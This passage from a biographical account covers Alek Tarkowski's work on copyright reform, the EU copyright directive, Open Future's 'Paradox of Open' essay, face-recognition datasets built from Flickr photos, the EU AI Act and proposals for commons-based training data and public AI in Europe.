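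Tarkowski was also interested in why the law had so little influence on behaviour. A foundation that promoted legal sources of culture had reported that Poles knew more than before about which sources were legal. When the repeat survey came out, Tarkowski said its results proved that this knowledge did not affect what people did. The results did not prove this, because people might have shared more without that knowledge. *Copyright Law in Transition. Culture Versus Social Norms And Perceptions*, which he published with Danielewicz in 2013, examined the gap between copyright law and what people consider acceptable.

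Such a gap can support opposite policies. A publisher may see it as a reason for better public education and stricter enforcement. *Circulations of Culture*, which Tarkowski co-wrote, had argued that the state should balance copyright owners' interests against the public good and not base its cultural policy on dividing people into honest buyers and thieves.

### The European copyright directive

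Much of copyright law is made in Brussels, so Polish campaigners could achieve only so much in Warsaw. In September 2016 the European Commission proposed a new copyright directive, and Tarkowski worked on it through Centrum Cyfrowe and Communia, the association for the digital public domain. Communia wanted more uses of copyrighted works to be legal without permission, and opposed new rights for publishers and new duties for online platforms. The EU adopted the directive in April 2019, with mixed results for the campaign:

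| Subject | What Communia wanted | What the directive contains |
|---|---|---|
| Teaching | A broad exception for everyone who teaches, which licences could not override | An exception for educational establishments, which countries may switch off where suitable licences are available |
| Text and data mining (analysing works by computer) | Freedom for anyone with lawful access | Freedom for research and heritage institutions; for others, only if the rights holder has not opted out |
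| Old works of art | No new copyright in copies of works already out of copyright | The same, for faithful copies of visual art |
| News | No new right for press publishers | A two-year right over online use by companies, with exceptions for links and very short extracts |
| Platforms | No duty that would lead to automatic filtering | Liability for users' uploads unless the platform makes its best efforts to license works and block infringing copies |

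Some of the gains were limited. Under the teaching exception, a teacher may now put a worksheet with a copyrighted photograph on the school's password-protected website, unless the country has given priority to a suitable licence. Posting the worksheet publicly for other schools still requires permission or an open licence.

The rule on platforms, Article 17, was the campaign's biggest defeat. A large video site can hardly check every upload by hand, so in practice it has to use software, which can't reliably tell a parody from a pirated copy. The directive does require platforms to leave parodies and quotations online, and it exempts non-profit encyclopedias such as Wikipedia. Poland voted against the directive and challenged parts of Article 17 in the EU's Court of Justice. The court upheld the article in 2022, but ruled out filters that can't adequately distinguish lawful uploads from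 unlawful ones.

Many organisations lobbied on the directive, so neither the gains nor the defeats can be attributed to Tarkowski personally. He left Centrum Cyfrowe in 2020 to start Open Future and later joined his old foundation's oversight board.

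## Open Future and policy on AI and the digital commons

Tarkowski and Paul Keller, who is now president of Communia, set up Open Future as a Dutch foundation in 2020 and launched it on 5 March 2021. Open Future (2021) announced that it would strengthen European campaigns for open access to knowledge and culture, and try to get their principles into EU digital policy.

Open Future's founding agenda drew on *A Vision for Shared Digital Europe*, an alternative digital policy for the EU that Tarkowski had co-written. It set out principles for creating digital public spaces that would not run on the logic of the commercial internet. A regulator can fine a social network or make it change its rules, but people who want to leave still need somewhere to go. In the founding agenda, Keller and Tarkowski argued that Europe had to build public alternatives as well as control the dominant platforms.

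Arcadia, the charitable fund of Lisbet Rausing and Peter Baldwin, helped to launch the think tank with a four-year grant of about €1 million, which has since run out. Open Future's *Annual report 2025* (2026) puts its income for 2025 at €630,439. Two EU-funded projects supplied 45 per cent of this, and the Open Society Foundations about 20 per cent. Open Future's *Transparency* lists no large technology company among its funders. The reliance on EU money is awkward because the EU was helping to pay for advice to spend more on the kind of work Open Future does. As policy lead of NGI Commons, one of the two projects, Open Future wrote proposals for what the EU should fund in its next long-term budget.

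The other project, CommonsDB, is a prototype registry of works that are out of copyright or openly licensed. If the geography teacher finds the photograph of the river delta on a website that has removed the photographer's name and the licence, the teacher can drop the file into a browser tool, which computes a fingerprint from the picture itself and looks it up in the registry. By early 2026 the registry held more than 700,000 declarations about the legal status of works, which would still be too few for most searches to find a match.

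Open Future is a remote team of six under three co-directors. As director of strategy, Tarkowski writes white papers and policy briefs, consults other organisations on them and speaks at events. He and Keller form the executive board, which runs the foundation.

### The Paradox of Open

On launch day the founders published an essay about the movement they had worked in for almost 20 years. Keller and Tarkowski (2021), in *The Paradox of Open*, took back some of its early optimism. The full text on Open Future's site makes the argument in roughly these steps:

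1. The open movement expected free sharing on the internet to spread power. Anyone could build on shared knowledge, and volunteers could produce it together.
2. This worked only in places. Openness did well where many people built one common resource, such as Wikipedia, or where somebody required it, as funders do with research and teaching materials.
3. Meanwhile a few platforms took over most everyday sharing. They let people copy and remix inside their own services and on their own terms, so open licences make almost no difference there.
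4. Anyone may use an open resource, but whoever has the best means to exploit it gains the most.
5. Opening a resource therefore challenges those who controlled access to it, but it can also strengthen companies that are already dominant.

Keller and Tarkowski concluded that openness alone gave little protection against abuses of power. In their view, activists had missed this because they saw the platforms as allies against publishers and record companies. Keller and Tarkowski wanted to keep openness but redefine it as managing resources for the public benefit, with limits where sharing does harm.

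In 2016, when he called for active policies, Tarkowski worried about open textbooks that hardly anyone used. The essay deals with the opposite problem, open material that powerful companies use very well.

### Photographs and face recognition

Tarkowski soon had a test case in face recognition. In Open Future's *Launch of the AI_Commons white paper* (2022), he explained that the team had chosen to study it because it bore on the paradox. He wrote up the findings with Zuzanna Warso, Open Future's director of research.

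*AI_Commons* (Tarkowski and Warso, 2023) reports that people had put almost 400 million photographs on Flickr under Creative Commons licences by 2014. That year researchers from Yahoo Labs, Snapchat and two other organisations packaged about 100 million of them into a dataset called YFCC100M. Another group used it to make MegaFace, a set of 3 million photographs that became a standard tool for training and testing face recognition. In 2019 the researcher Adam Harvey drew attention to MegaFace, whose users included the military and surveillance industries.

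Suppose a wedding guest photographs a friend and posts the picture under CC BY. The guest has agreed to let others use the picture, but the friend has not, and software trained on the picture learns from the friend's face. A Creative Commons licence can't settle this because it covers copyright, not the friend's privacy.

Tarkowski and Warso wrote that the case did not seem to breach the licences, but they also reported Harvey's finding that dataset makers had not credited photographers and had ignored limits on commercial use. Some of the experts they interviewed thought such breaches irrelevant, because American fair use or European data-mining exceptions might allow the copying without any licence. If so, a stricter licence would not have protected the friend either.

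They held the makers and owners of the datasets mainly responsible, but expected Flickr and Creative Commons to help, for instance by giving clearer guidance on privacy. Tarkowski was on the Creative Commons board at the time. They also considered ways to trace reuse, let people opt out and stop researchers from using discredited datasets. But they thought it more important to build new, properly governed datasets than to police the old ones.

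The case shows that open sharing can harm people who never agreed to it. It is weaker evidence that openness concentrates power, because the largest social networks already had their users' photographs. Without open datasets, universities and small firms might have fallen even further behind.

### Critics of the essay

James Boyle, the legal scholar whose analogy with the enclosure of common land Tarkowski had borrowed in 2007, argued in *Misunderestimating openness* that the whole essay failed to compare openness with the alternative. The powerful gain more from almost any system, he wrote, so the useful question is whether they would gain even more if everything were closed. He doubted that anyone had ever expected openness alone to produce a just society. He wanted competition law, privacy law and interoperability rules to deal with the platforms, and feared that an open movement that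 took on all these causes would do none of them well. He also mocked the essay's statement that the copyright wars were "almost over". The EU had just pushed platforms towards expensive copyright filters, which make it harder for new competitors to emerge.

Balázs Bodó, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, thought Keller and Tarkowski were still too attached to openness. A traditional commons has boundaries, such as a village's rules about who may graze animals on its pasture. The digital commons was left open to everyone on the theory that copying uses nothing up. But in *Beyond the fetish of open*, Bodó argued that bloggers who got free illustrations gained little compared with Google, which could train AI on the same pictures. He saw this as reason enough to limit who may exploit open resources. He called openness a tool and wanted activists to ask in each case what they hoped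 to achieve with it.

Other replies were friendlier. Zygmuntowski (2023) disagreed with Boyle in *Gatekeepers of open*, written during a fellowship at Open Future. *How Openness Becomes Exclusionary* (2022) made a different criticism, that online communities which call themselves open often lack diversity.

Keller and Tarkowski responded in Open Future's *Paradox of Open Redux* (2023). They still supported openness without added restrictions for material such as public data that contains no personal information, but proposed stronger rules where openness alone is not enough. A city could publish its bus timetables for anyone to use, including Google, while access to a collection of face images would have to be controlled. They also wrote that copyright reform was still necessary, which more or less withdrew the claim Boyle had mocked. They did not say whether a more closed internet would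 have distributed power any better.

### AI risk and the EU AI Act

Tarkowski discussed the dangers of AI in a 2022 podcast for the Open Source Initiative. He liked the term "automated decision-making" because it connects AI to problems that people already know. In Poland, for example, officials asked people applying for unemployment benefits about ten questions, and a system used the answers to approve or reject their applications. The privacy group Panoptykon found that the whole algorithm would fit in a spreadsheet. Tarkowski thought the case still mattered because a machine was making decisions about people. Machine learning makes the problem harder because outsiders can't easily inspect how the system reaches its answers.

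Tarkowski supported the ban on social scoring in the draft EU AI Act. He described impact assessments, transparency and human oversight as the draft's main safeguards for high-risk uses, such as hiring, policing and the treatment of migrants. He wanted lawmakers to review the lists of dangerous uses regularly. He also warned that a law could not give a school system the expertise to judge the AI it buys, so governments had to pay for that expertise separately.

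He did not offer open source as the solution, saying that much AI software is already built on open code and that this does nothing about the black boxes or the possible harms. The conversation did not cover catastrophic risk or alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals their makers intend.

The AI Act then raised the narrower question of whether developers who give their models away should have the same duties as those who sell them. Some release only open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download but whose training data and code may stay secret. Open Future's *Undermining the foundation of open source AI?* warned that an early draft of the Act could deter open development, which it described as a check on large companies' opaque systems.

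In July 2023 Open Future published *Supporting Open Source and Open Science in the EU AI Act* with Creative Commons, EleutherAI, GitHub, Hugging Face and LAION. The joint position paper called for proportionate requirements on large general-purpose models, with separate treatment for open-source development. Tarkowski's contribution to the paper is unclear.

The coalition got some of what it asked for. According to Orrick's *The EU AI Act* (2024), the final Act exempts providers of open models from drawing up technical documentation and from supplying information to companies that build on the model, unless the model poses a systemic risk.

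As parts of the Act's final text became public, Tarkowski posted that it was a problem to exempt open-source AI from transparency duties on the assumption that its developers would be transparent anyway. The Act is stricter than his post suggested, because providers of open models must still meet other requirements, including rules on disclosing training data. But it does not define precisely which systems count as open source, a gap that Kazeeva, a researcher in Austria, also criticised. In December 2025 Open Future accused major AI companies of ignoring the rules on training data despite promising to comply.

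Open weights also carry a risk of misuse that more transparency would not remove. If criminals misuse a model that runs on a company's own servers, the company can close their accounts. After it has released the weights, it can't recall the copies, and users can strip out the safeguards. Tarkowski and Warso had met the same difficulty with datasets. The owners of MegaFace and another collection, DukeMTMC, took them down, but copies and derivatives remained. Open Future argues that open models keep large companies in check, but this does not address misuse by everyone else. The Centre for Future Generations' *AI preparedness robust policy options for Europe* recommends funding research into models that are safer to release openly. If the research succeeds, that would keep the benefits of openness.

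### Training data as a commons

Tarkowski has written more about training data than about model weights. In *Commons-Based Data Set Governance for AI*, Tarkowski and Warso (2024) started from two problems that seem to call for opposite solutions: small developers and researchers lack good public data, and people have misused the public data that exists. One of their examples was a dataset by LAION, an ally in the AI Act campaign, that contained links to illegal content.

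Their solution was to let the degree of access depend on the material. Mozilla's Common Voice offers voice recordings openly, although they are personal data, while UK Biobank restricts its medical data to research. Wikipedia is open to everyone, but HathiTrust, which holds digitised library collections, lets researchers analyse books without handing them out to read. All such collections, in the authors' view, should follow six principles:

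- Share as much as possible, with the necessary restrictions.
- Document where the data came from.
- Respect the choices of the people who made the works or appear in the data.
- Protect the commons, for instance by returning some of the value to it.
- Keep the quality high.
- Put a trusted institution in charge and involve the community.

Under these rules, the institution managing the wedding photograph would have to record its source and consider what the friend wanted. It could give a university team access and refuse a surveillance company. These steps cost money and make the dataset smaller, which puts the institution at a disadvantage to developers who scrape the web.

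Tarkowski (2025) extended the argument in a white paper with the Open Source Initiative, based on a two-day workshop in Paris. Open Future's *Data Governance in Open Source AI* says that open-source AI needs to move beyond open data to more ways of sharing data. Tarkowski also wanted people other than developers and dataset compilers to have a say. The paper covers practical work such as preparing data, signalling authors' preferences and paying contributors back.

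So far the results are mostly further papers and plans. Spain's open data portal, datos.gob.es (2025), presented the white paper's advice to its readers. Open Future talked to European libraries about pooling their digitised out-of-copyright books and published an outline for such a collection. Tarkowski also took the idea to the EU's planned Data Labs, which are to gather data for AI developers. In *A data pathway to building public AI*, he argued that more data would serve the public only if the labs adopted commons-based rules.

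### Public AI

Data is one part of a larger plan for public AI, meaning AI built under public accountability and transparent governance, with equitable access as a goal. In May 2025 Open Future and the Bertelsmann Stiftung, a German foundation, published a white paper that treated AI as public infrastructure. Tarkowski and Felix Sieker turned the idea into recommendations for the EU.

In *European Public AI*, Tarkowski and Sieker (2026) described an industry in which a few companies outside Europe control everything from computing power to finished applications. They thought the EU's plans might deepen Europe's dependence on these companies. On computing power, they recommended that Europe use its Frontier AI Initiative to build its own capacity for open-source AI.

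European governments may be unable to keep up with the largest AI companies, which spend far more on computing. This matters somewhat less because public AI has a narrower purpose. In its summary, Bertelsmann Stiftung's *European Public AI* rejects the principle of "AI first" and accepts that in some areas the responsible decision is to use no AI. A hospital doesn't need the world's most powerful model to summarise records in Polish. But if a commercial tool does the job much better, the hospital will probably buy it.

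Keller has criticised GPT-NL, a Dutch language model that runs into this problem. The project excludes training data that copyright law would allow it to use, and in June 2026 he wrote on Open Future's site that the result "cannot compete". He preferred to give authors a right to payment instead of a right to refuse. This partly conflicts with the principle that datasets should respect authors' choices.

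The brief has reached EU policymakers, but there is little sign yet that it has changed policy. Two members of the European Parliament hosted its launch in Brussels on 13 January 2026, according to Open Future's *Public AI and Europe's Digital Sovereignty* (2026). Open Future had earlier helped to organise an open letter about the legal problems of European open-source developers. The Commission's reply acknowledged the concerns and pointed to the coming review of the copyright directive. In June 2026 Europeana, the European platform for digitised heritage, made its own case for public AI, with contributions from more than 400 professionals. This is the best evidence that the idea has spread, although Open Future's *The cultural heritage sector makes the case for Public AI* says that Open Future wrote an early concept note for it.

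### Open source strategy and Wikimedia

In January 2026 the European Commission asked for evidence on a planned strategy for "open digital ecosystems", which linked open-source software to Europe's independence from foreign technology. In its *Response to the European Open Digital Ecosystems Strategy* (2026), Open Future welcomed the focus on open source but wanted the EU to treat such software as a digital commons, not only as a product, and to support the communities that maintain it. The Commission adopted an open source strategy on 3 June as part of a wider package on technological sovereignty (European Commission, *Commission boosts open and interoperable digital ecosystems for public administrations*, 2026). Two weeks later Tarkowski and colleagues published a response, *Beyond Open Source*.

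Tarkowski had also served on the Commission's expert group on AI and data in education. Since joining the board of Wikimedia Europe in 2025, he has applied his argument about power to Wikipedia, which AI companies use heavily as training data. In December 2025 he called for Wikimedia to have a seat at the Agentic AI Foundation, where he thought large technology companies were setting the rules for AI agents. By then, Open Future was also working with Wikimedia Switzerland, one of its funders, on an AI strategy for the Wikimedia movement.
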